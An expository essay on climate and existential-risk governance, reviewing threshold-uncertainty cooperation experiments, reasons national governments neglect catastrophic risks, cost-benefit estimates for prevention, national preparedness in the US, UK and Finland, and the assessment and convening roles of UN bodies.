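Economists often describe free-riding as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if all contributed. In a coordination game, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a philosophy paper, gives a climate example. Suppose that warming above 2°C would be catastrophic, and that the world cannot stay below it unless large emitters such as China and the United States cut their emissions. If a large emitter is confident enough that the others will cut theirs, it gains by doing the same, because its own cuts then prevent the catastrophe. If it expects the others to fail, it may prefer to keep the money, because its cuts alone would not prevent the catastrophe.

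Such a game has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone does enough and one in which nobody does anything. All the players prefer the first, so they mainly need assurance that the others will do their part. Talking can provide it, because a player has good reason to keep a promise that the others believe. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player would gain by breaking that promise.

### A game with poker chips

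In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this reasoning on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, and the instructions did not mention climate change. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. The two prices represented cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Players had €11 to spend on chips and kept whatever they didn't spend. Every player received 5 cents for each chip their group contributed. Each also had a separate €20, which could not be spent on chips but ensured that nobody lost money overall.

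In the simplest version, every player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If everyone gave that much, each player received €7.50 from the project and finished with €12.50, in addition to the €20. A player who gave nothing while the other nine gave their shares would save €6 but cause the catastrophe and finish with €2.75. If the others gave nothing, no player could reach 150 chips alone, so giving nothing was the best choice.

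Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these announcements, but they were not binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money.

Ten groups played each of four versions. In one version, the loss and the threshold were both known. In the other three, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel set the uncertain values after the players had contributed.

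| What was uncertain | Mean target proposed | Mean total of pledges | Mean group contribution | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Loss and threshold | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, groups avoided catastrophe in 18 of 20 games, and uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Each failure happened because one player gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, catastrophe was certain in 16 of 20 games and at least 80 percent likely in the other four, and the wheel then produced a catastrophe in all four.

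Pledges were also less reliable when the threshold was uncertain. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent gave less than they had pledged, and the average group contributed about half of what it had promised. Many players used their announcements to encourage others. A group needed 200 chips to be safe, but some players proposed fewer because they thought a lower target would be more believable.

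An uncertain threshold makes the expensive chips a poor purchase for each player. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip within that range cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to a player who would lose €15. The 5-cent return brings the buyer's benefit to 20 cents for a chip that costs €1. The group gets €2 of benefit, so everyone would like the others to buy, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

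The students contributed more than purely selfish players, who would have given nothing. In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, 36 percent gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. These contributions earned the group some money, but most groups gave too little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg saw a parallel in the climate talks, where governments agreed in 2009 to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged too little to do so. This only weakly supports their explanation, since ordinary free-riding would lead to the same shortfall.

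### How much uncertainty cooperation can bear

A narrower range for the threshold makes each chip more valuable. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160 chips, each chip within the range cuts the risk by five percentage points, so an expensive chip benefits its buyer by €0.80, which is less than it costs. If the range is 145 to 155, the benefit rises to €1.55, which is more than the chip costs. The benefit equals the cost when the range is about 16 chips wide.

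Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students and five versions of the game. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups were certain to avoid catastrophe and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance. When the range was 140 to 160 or 135 to 165, all ten groups failed. The share of players who kept their pledges fell from 98 percent with a known threshold to 80, 55 and 46 percent as the range widened, and to 18 percent when it ran from 100 to 200. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a second confirmation.

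These students played only once and knew the range from the start. Governments meet repeatedly, and scientists may learn more about a threshold as the world approaches it. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore spread the game over ten rounds in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). Their 240 participants at the University of Western Australia played in groups of six. Each had 40 dollars and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 dollars a round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left.

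Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, while the rest knew only that it lay between 0 and 240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to 84–156 dollars, and others received one that narrowed it to 108–132. The less precise warning had little effect. After the more precise one, contributions rose to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along, and 70 percent of groups reached 120 dollars, compared with 30 percent of those that received no warning. The rise in contributions was statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference in success could have been due to chance.

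Even these better-informed groups mostly aimed for the middle of the range, which left about an even chance of disaster. Contributing 22 dollars each instead of 20 would have made them completely safe, but only 20 percent of the groups gave enough. People who treated a threat to humanity's survival the same way would leave a large risk of catastrophe.

A warning may also show that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell examined this case in 2026 in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 online participants in groups of five. Each participant had 40 tokens, and the rules were otherwise similar. Two sets of groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was near 150. The table gives the percentage of groups that contributed at least 100 tokens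 and at least 150 tokens.

| What the group knew about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | Not compared |
| 50–150 | 80% | Not compared |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |
| Exactly 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |

Both warnings raised contributions sharply, but few groups reached the new threshold in the little time left. A group that had given 60 tokens by the halfway point needed to give another 90, and could give at most 100 in the remaining rounds.

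Only 64 percent of groups succeeded even though all of them knew from the start that they needed 150 tokens, so knowledge alone can't be relied on. The size of the contribution required probably explains much of the failure. Sharing the 150 tokens equally left each player with 10, while a player who gave nothing and suffered the catastrophe kept 4. With a threshold of 100, cooperation left each player with 20.

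### What scientific bodies can contribute

In the Magdeburg games, cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the loss had no effect. Scientific assessment bodies can therefore help by narrowing the uncertainty about where danger begins, as well as by describing how bad it would be. But partial progress may bring no political benefit. Every group still failed when the range of possible thresholds was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, a large scientific improvement.

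It also matters who pays for the knowledge and who receives it. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which players tend to copy those who do better and can pay to learn where the threshold is. Cheap information helped groups avoid disaster, but expensive information made them less successful. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk. False information reduced success, and large amounts of it brought cooperation close to collapse. The players follow very simple rules, but the results support having a trusted public body that publishes its findings to everyone without charge.

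Scientists are far from knowing climate thresholds with the necessary precision. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the threshold for losing the great polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, a range of about 22 percent either side of the midpoint. The only uncertain range in which any of their groups secured safety was about 3 percent either side. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never reduce this uncertainty to nearly zero. *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026), a summary by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that the brief, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, also acknowledges uncertainty about the timing and thresholds of individual tipping points.

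Early-warning methods are less precise than the warnings in the games. Many look for signs that a system is recovering more slowly from disturbances, which can happen as it nears a tipping point. But *Time Irreversibility as an Indicator of Approaching Tipping Points in Earth Subsystems* (2026) points out that unrelated noise can produce the same slowdown and set off a false alarm. Many climate records are too short or have too many gaps for reliable warnings, according to the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions*. In *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, Christiansen and Yang (2026) still regard the reliability of such indicators for the climate as an open question. A false alarm could also reduce trust in a scientific body and make its next warning less useful.

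### From students to states

The experiments may underestimate cooperation against existential risks, because their players had little to lose. Cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If each Magdeburg player had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have moved from about 16 chips to about 158. An expensive chip would then have been worth buying even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, provided the others were contributing too. Extinction is a far greater loss relative to the cost of most safeguards. But Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15, so they did not test this, and the argument holds only if governments give the loss its full weight.

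The number of players also differs. In the games with a known threshold, only 2 of the 200 students broke their pledges badly, and each ruined the result for a group of ten. If each of 195 states had the same 1 percent chance of defaulting, the chance of at least one default would be 86 percent. States can guard against this by doing more than the minimum when their efforts add up. That doesn't work when the weakest effort decides the outcome, as in laboratory safety.

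States also differ greatly in wealth and power, while the players in these experiments were equals. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* reports that groups whose members started with unequal funds reached thresholds less often, especially in the early rounds, when many contributed too much or too little. Richer players tended to give more money but a smaller share of what they had. Communication can ease this problem. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, in which the software made three poor players contribute the maximum in the opening rounds and three rich players contribute nothing. Without communication, the rich continued to give much less than the poor. When players could make pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and the group was much more likely to avoid catastrophe.

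Inequality can help states cooperate when a few large ones are indispensable, because they have fewer partners to reassure and each can see that its own failure would be decisive. But a powerful state can also threaten the others or refuse inspection, which a rich player in a laboratory experiment cannot do. States in an arms race also gain from the danger itself, while the players gain only the money they save.

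The results are more encouraging when players interact repeatedly. With an uncertain threshold, groups had almost no chance of avoiding catastrophe in the single-round games, but an average chance of 42 percent in the 2025 experiment. Part of this difference may come from the design, because the possible thresholds in the 2025 game started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg did nothing to prevent catastrophe. In the 2026 experiment, the pledges that players made halfway through predicted their total contributions better than their opening pledges did. Hurlstone and colleagues take this as a reason to ask governments for new climate pledges when the science changes. They also warn that nobody can match the tokens and ranges in their game closely to the real climate problem.

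Applying these findings to other existential risks is harder still. Some problems besides climate change seem to have thresholds, such as the amount of debris that would make an orbit unusable. But no scientist can name a number of warheads, risky experiments or powerful AI systems at which catastrophe begins. Each additional one may just make catastrophe more likely, in which case each state faces the ordinary temptation to free-ride. Players in the experiments also knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. Governments facing an unprecedented danger don't know such probabilities, and as Fernández Domingos and colleagues note, earlier research found that uncertainty is especially harmful when people do not know the odds. Even so, people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so evidence that a danger has a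 threshold could be useful before anyone can locate it.

Finally, each player decided alone and could act at once. A government that accepts a scientific warning may still need a budget, a law and the agreement of several ministries before it can act. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate*, an update on a group called the Climate Emergencies Forum, describes a lack of institutions ready to respond to warnings of climate tipping points. Officials would need the authority to act, an agreed level of danger that triggers action, and a plan prepared in advance.

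## Why do national governments so rarely take charge of these risks?

Free-riding explains why a government might wait for others to act, but not why it would neglect a measure that would be worth taking for its own country's sake even if no other country helped. Much of that neglect has domestic causes: elections, how people judge rare dangers, and how governments divide up their work.

### Elections come sooner than catastrophes

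If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such war is about 63 percent over a century but only about 4 percent over a four-year term of office. A leader who ignores the danger will therefore probably leave office before anything happens. A leader who spends heavily on prevention bears the cost at once and has little to show for it, because voters can't tell whether the spending prevented a war.

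In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. The article describes nuclear deterrence as a "front-loaded" good because countries with nuclear weapons gain status and what many people believe is a lower risk of conventional war now, while most of the expected harm falls on later generations. Each generation may therefore gain on balance from keeping the weapons, until one suffers a nuclear war.

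Many voters see the danger but consider more immediate problems more important. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50 percent. Yet in mid-2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem. Rendall also cites research from the 1980s on why Americans had not chosen nuclear war as the most important problem. Respondents most often said that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were immediate problems.

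Evidence from more ordinary disasters suggests that politicians respond to voters' priorities. In a 2009 study of American presidential elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about 15 dollars in later damage. Stone (2009) argues more generally that democracies provide too little insurance against risk because people face different risks. That reasoning applies better to floods than to extinction, which threatens everyone.

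Elections can't be the whole explanation, because governments that do not fear losing elections neglect the same dangers. According to Rendall, neither Russia nor the United States has seriously tried to find a lasting solution to the problem of nuclear weapons. Rendall's main exception is Mikhail Gorbachev, who led a one-party state and was deeply worried about nuclear war.

A minister must also justify spending to taxpayers, although many of the people it would protect are foreigners or not yet born. Governments sometimes count such people anyway. The Biden administration included harm to people abroad when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide emissions, and American agencies used that estimate when deciding how strictly to regulate power plants.

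### Dangers that nobody has lived through

Governments often tighten safety rules after a disaster frightens the public. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener coined the phrase "tragedy of the uncommons" for the neglect of dangers too rare to prompt this response. In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, but they can see the stock fall and learn to protect it. They cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once. Wiener (2016) considers this inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, the best argument for acting in advance.

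Wiener's (2010) OECD talk, *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, set out several causes of the neglect. People judge how serious a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no worldwide catastrophe to recall. Their concern also does not rise in proportion to the number of possible deaths, an effect psychologists call mass numbing. Rendall describes an experiment in which one war killed eight times as many people as another, but participants treated it as only twice as large. Finally, the threat of punishment loses its force when a catastrophe could destroy the institutions responsible for it, or when those institutions expect a bailout.

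Wiener suggested that these effects reverse the usual disagreement between experts and the public. The public often worries more than experts do about unusual dangers with vivid examples, such as terrorism, but experts may worry more about extreme risks that have no example.

Nuclear war doesn't fully fit this account, since people can picture Hiroshima and, in the surveys, thought another attack quite likely. Rendall replies that most people alive today are too young to remember Hiroshima. In 2019, about a quarter of young Russians couldn't name a single occasion when the bomb had been used. A long period without an accident can also make people complacent. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a run of successful flights had made NASA officials less concerned about small flaws in the shuttle's design.

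Wiener also warned governments against becoming obsessed with extreme risks. The lower the probability they consider, the more disasters they can imagine, and a precaution against one may make another more likely. Wiener wanted an office at the centre of government to weigh these dangers against each other and prompt other agencies to act. The model was the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews proposed American regulations for the White House.

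### Can a greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

Officials usually give a benefit less weight the further off it is, which economists call discounting. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the risk of extinction is itself a reason to discount, because a future benefit is worth nothing if nobody survives to enjoy it.

In their model, humanity faces a constant probability *M* of extinction each year. Each person also faces a yearly probability *m* of dying from other causes, so a selfish person gives next year a weight of (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves can disregard *m* if the population is constant, because a birth makes up for each death. Births cannot make up for extinction, so this person gives a weight of 1 − *M* to next year and (1 − *M*)<sup>*t*</sup> to a benefit *t* years away.

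Suppose a sea wall costs 80 today and will prevent damage worth 100 in fifty years. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, the benefit is worth about 95 today, and a government should build the wall. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the benefit is worth about 61, so the wall is not worth building. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction.

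The last step of this argument is weaker than the rest because the model contains no decision about prevention. A sea wall leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, whereas prevention is meant to reduce it. But we can extend the example by supposing that each year of human survival is worth 1. The expected value of all the years to come, including this one, is then 1/*M*, which is 100 if the annual risk is 1 percent and 50 if it is 2 percent.

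A measure that permanently cut the annual risk by a tenth of a percentage point would add about 11 to this total if the risk started at 1 percent, but less than 3 if it started at 2 percent. A small improvement is therefore worth less in a more dangerous world, as the paradox suggests. But a measure that cut the risk to 0.1 percent would raise the total to 1,000 in either case, adding 950 in the more dangerous world and 900 in the safer one. Growiec and Prettner allow for such an exception when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk.

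The paradox probably explains little of what governments do now. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians behave as if the risk of extinction were about zero, and a risk that politicians ignore can't make them impatient. Governments also have other, larger reasons to discount. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite instructions for American agencies to discount at 3 and 7 percent a year. At 7 percent, the benefit of the sea wall is worth only about 3 today, even with no risk of extinction.

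### Risks that no ministry owns

In most governments, health officials prepare for pandemics, defence officials deal with nuclear weapons and a space agency watches for asteroids. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022) criticised American agencies for handling such threats separately, with different priorities, resources and urgency. According to the article, the United States had never made a co-ordinated, government-wide assessment of global catastrophic risks.

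Some division of labour is sensible, because tracking a virus and tracking a missile require different skills. But it can discourage measures that help against several dangers at once. A large food reserve would be useful after a nuclear war, a super-volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, but a ministry responsible for only one of these would have to pay for the whole reserve itself, so it has reason to wait for another ministry to build it. Free-riding can therefore occur within a government as well as between governments.

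*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), a briefing from UNDRR and the International Science Council, examines these problems of responsibility. It draws on a literature review, expert consultations and 254 survey responses about which of 302 known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. It identifies ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and international war, and adds climate change and AI as forces that could make other hazards worse.

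The briefing lists unclear shared responsibility as one of ten failures of governance. When a danger concerns several governments, unclear roles and bureaucratic and political barriers can prevent them from forming a common plan. The briefing gives the example of the European migrant crisis of 2015–16, when more than a million displaced people arrived and governments often shifted the burden onto their neighbours. Stauffer and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 as an example of poor co-ordination within one country. An independent investigation blamed people rather than nature for the disaster, and poor communication between the regulators, the plant's operator and the government made it worse.

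None of the ten examples was a global catastrophe, so they illustrate the argument more than they test it. Still, Stauffer and colleagues think the scale of these risks means that central parts of government will probably have to deal with them, and should not simply add them to the work of disaster agencies. A prime minister's office can settle a dispute between the health and defence ministries, which a disaster agency usually can't. But the prime minister's office is also under more pressure from the next election than most other offices, so it would need some staff whose work continues when the government changes.

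Officials may also leave these risks alone because they believe a global problem belongs to a global body. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Stauffer and colleagues describe confusion over roles, which is different from a belief that the UN should take over. A national plan that omits extinction is also weak evidence, since the officials who wrote it may have thought the danger too unlikely or assumed that another ministry was dealing with it. Interviews or internal papers in which officials gave the UN's role as their reason for doing nothing would be much better evidence.

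National governments rarely take charge of these risks, even though they publicly accepted the main responsibility for disaster risk when they endorsed the Sendai Framework. Recent American policy also assigns the work to federal agencies, states, companies and households, and none of it to the UN.

### What prevention is worth to one large country

Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing global catastrophes would benefit Americans far more than it costs them, even if future generations count for nothing. If they are right, the United States government can't justify low spending on the grounds that prevention is a poor use of its citizens' money. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual tenth of humanity.

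Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics and a 5 percent risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17 percent over the century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, or more than five in nine. An American alive today thus has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, which Shulman and Thornley put at about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

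They then propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine development, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Such a cut would save an expected 181,500 American lives. American agencies base the dollar value of a saved life on how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand for a slightly higher one. At 7 million dollars each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and that the benefits come only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is 646 billion dollars, of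 which about 517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. They also give a result for a higher value of life and a lower discount rate. The first row of the table shows what happens if the programme achieves only half of their cautious estimate.

| Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit to Americans | Benefit per dollar spent |
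|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the programme needs to cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. The whole case therefore depends on the size of the reduction, which nobody can measure. They defend their estimate only by saying that the programme would probably prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. Ord's estimates are also one person's judgement, and his figure for AI is especially speculative.

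The case for spending on pandemics is less exposed to this objection because it relies on the cost of a disaster that has happened and doesn't require a forecast about extinction. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at 16 trillion dollars. At that cost, it would be worth spending up to 32 billion dollars a year to cut the annual risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than this and reduce the risk by more.

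If Shulman and Thornley are roughly right, free-riding can't be the main reason for the shortfall in the largest countries. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, yet on these figures their share of the benefit exceeds the cost of the whole programme. An American government might still hold back, hoping that China or Europe would pay first. But if nobody else pays, it loses by waiting, so domestic causes must explain much of the neglect.

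Free-riding remains a good explanation when measures are more expensive or states are smaller. Shulman and Thornley imagine a trillion-dollar programme that also cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would not be worth funding for the United States alone, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Even the 400-billion-dollar programme would bring Finland, with about 5.6 million people, a benefit of only about 11 billion dollars at the same value per life, so even a farsighted Finnish government could not justify paying for it alone.

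### Who has taken charge

To take charge of a risk, a government needs to make a particular office responsible for it and include extreme cases in its official assessments. It also needs laws and budgets that keep the work going when ministers change. The United States has one of the few national laws specifically on global catastrophic risk. The United Kingdom relies on a general emergency system, and Finland relies on long-established preparations for war and interrupted trade.

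The American law began as the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a bill that two senators introduced that June to establish a committee drawn from several agencies. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee would have judged whether the government's plans to keep functioning were adequate for each risk. The law that Congress passed in December 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, instead put the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of an assessment. They must consult many officials, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Geological Survey, and report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that.

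The assessment must list possible threats, even very unlikely ones, and estimate the total risk over the next thirty years. The law also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, including one that disables several levels of critical infrastructure for a long time. It gives the United States a named lead and requires the country to consider extreme cases. However, the law deals with assessment and response more than prevention, and the lead is a disaster agency and its parent department, the arrangement that Stauffer and colleagues advised against.

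The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the department. According to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), it came out around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Willis, Narayanan and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids and super-volcanoes to stay level or fall, and the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to grow. The risk from AI also appeared to be growing, but they could not say with any confidence by how much.

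They found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80 percent. They recommended federally funded research to reduce such uncertainty, plans for risks where the evidence is good enough, and more international co-operation. But their report does not necessarily represent the department's policy, and no agency has to follow its advice.

American policy then changed direction. According to the news site MeriTalk, a presidential order of March 2025 made preparedness mainly the job of states, local governments and individuals, with the federal government in support. The order set deadlines of 90 days for a national strategy and 240 days for a national register of risks, according to BillTrack50's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. The strategy appeared in June 2026, about a year late, and the register was still to come.

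The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for realistic assessments of risk rather than "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". It mentions wildfires and space weather but not pandemics, nuclear war or the 2022 law. It does leave the federal government in charge of events that no state can manage alone, which would include any global catastrophe. The demand for realism is also partly justified, since Wiener warns about endless scenarios and Willis and colleagues found a lack of evidence on AI. But if officials treat every event without a precedent as speculative, they will exclude human extinction, which cannot have one. By 2026, the clearest public result of the American law was one assessment, and the next is not due until 2033.

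The United Kingdom has no law on global catastrophic risk. Since 2008 it has published a national risk register, based on a secret assessment, and it assigns each risk to a lead department. The 2023 edition described 89 risks, including a pandemic that could kill up to 840,000 people in the country, so British officials do consider very severe cases. But the highest category of impact starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a major accident and the end of the country would get the same impact rating. The register also covers only the next two to five years, about the length of a parliament.

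The public inquiry into COVID-19 found in July 2024 that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic, one of influenza. It recommended that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, take over preparation from lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole of government. In autumn 2025 the government held a large national pandemic exercise called Pegasus. By then it had regularly assessed risks and held at least one major rehearsal, mainly for dangers well short of extinction.

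Finland has done more to prepare its population, although it seldom describes the work in terms of existential risk. A 1992 law provides for emergency supplies, which a permanent agency manages with money largely from a levy on energy. The country keeps enough grain for at least six months. Another law requires larger buildings to have shelters, which have room for about 4.8 million people. Finnish ministries divide the work among themselves, as elsewhere, but senior officials from each ministry meet regularly to co-ordinate it.

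Finland also has a vivid precedent, which Wiener thought most countries lacked. It fought the Soviet Union in the Second World War and has a long border with Russia. Its preparations also avoid much of the free-riding problem, because its grain stocks feed Finns first. A small state can therefore have good reason to protect its own people from a catastrophe that it lacks the means to prevent. But those stocks and shelters would do little to make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely.

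## What can an international body do without enforcement power?

An international body can arrange how governments warn each other of a new danger, even if it cannot punish a state that ignores the warning. No country can decide this for all governments alone, although a country such as Finland can store grain for its own people. An international body can also assess risks, bring governments together, promote norms (shared expectations about how states should behave) and pool money or skills. This work depends on governments choosing to take part, and they pay for most of it.

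*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) argues that states set up permanent bodies, rather than dealing with each other directly, because such bodies offer centralisation and independence. Centralisation gives states a shared staff, meeting place and set of rules, which is more efficient than starting afresh with each problem. Independence gives that staff some freedom from any single government, so they can supply facts or broker a deal that a rival's diplomats could not. For example, a country in financial trouble may accept help from the International Monetary Fund that it would refuse from a former colonial power.

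Governments have mixed feelings about independence. It makes the staff useful, but it also lets them reach conclusions that a member dislikes.

### Assessing risks

An assessment body collects evidence that no single government has and presents it in a form they can all use. States value this because they might distrust a rival's figures. The climate assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are the best-known example, and the UN now also has a scientific panel on AI.

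The United Nations' *Global Risk Report* was the organisation's first attempt to compare many global risks at once. It came from a proposal in *Our Common Agenda*, the Secretary-General's 2021 report. Between February and May 2024, the UN surveyed officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups online about 28 risks, and it kept 1,111 responses from people in 136 countries. The results came out in July 2025, according to the research institute IISD.

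Respondents rated how well multilateral institutions, such as the UN and its agencies, could identify a risk in advance, make it less likely, and limit the damage if it happened. The scale ran from 1 (not at all able) to 7 (very able).

| Risk | Identifying it | Reducing its likelihood | Mitigating the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Inaction on climate change | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
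| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Biological risks | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Events in space | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

On average, respondents thought these institutions were better at identifying risks than at responding to them. The gap was widest for some of the risks that states have studied most. For weapons of mass destruction, the score for mitigating the damage was a full point lower than the score for identifying the risk. For AI, all three scores were close to 4, the middle of the scale, so respondents were not confident that institutions would even identify the risk.

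The survey also asked about barriers, and respondents could choose up to two per risk. They chose weak governance or co-ordination 1,568 times, lack of political consensus 1,388 times, and lack of trust and accountability 1,026 times. They chose inadequate funding only 640 times. These answers fit the view that the main obstacles are political, but "weak governance" could mean anything from a UN without powers to ministries that don't co-ordinate with each other.

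These figures all measure opinion. Each person rated preparedness for only five risks, assigned at random, so each score is based on about 200 ratings at most. Only 83 respondents represented member states, which leaves about 15 government ratings per risk. Almost half of all respondents were in Europe or North America, and many belonged to groups with formal ties to the UN. Such people might be inclined to favour joint action by governments, the most popular remedy.

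The survey is a particularly poor guide to existential risk. Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and the UN combined this with a likelihood score to rank the risks by importance. A scale that stops at 7 cannot show that extinction would be thousands of times worse than a financial crisis. Misinformation and disinformation ranked third, while weapons of mass destruction ranked sixteenth and AI seventeenth.

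An assessment can change what officials pay attention to. After this one, the Secretary-General promised a second survey report by December 2026 and a team to study how false information affects the UN's work. But no government has to change its plans because of a score. Assessment also fails when the important facts are secret, as they often are with weapons programmes and commercial AI research.

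### Convening governments

When a crisis breaks out, governments that distrust each other need someone to call a meeting and propose terms. In July 2022, while Russia and Ukraine were at war, the UN and Türkiye brokered an agreement under which Russia let ships carry grain out of Ukraine's Black Sea ports. Almost 33 million tonnes of food left under the agreement. Russia pulled out a year later, and the UN had no way to make it stay.

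The Secretary-General arranged that agreement without any special crisis powers. *Our Common Agenda* had proposed a more reliable arrangement, the Emergency Platform. In a policy brief of March 2023, Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to activate the platform whenever a severe enough shock affected many countries at once. The shock could be caused by a pandemic, the release of a biological agent, a large cyberattack or a major event in space. The platform would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others for a limited period, and ask each to make commitments and account for them.

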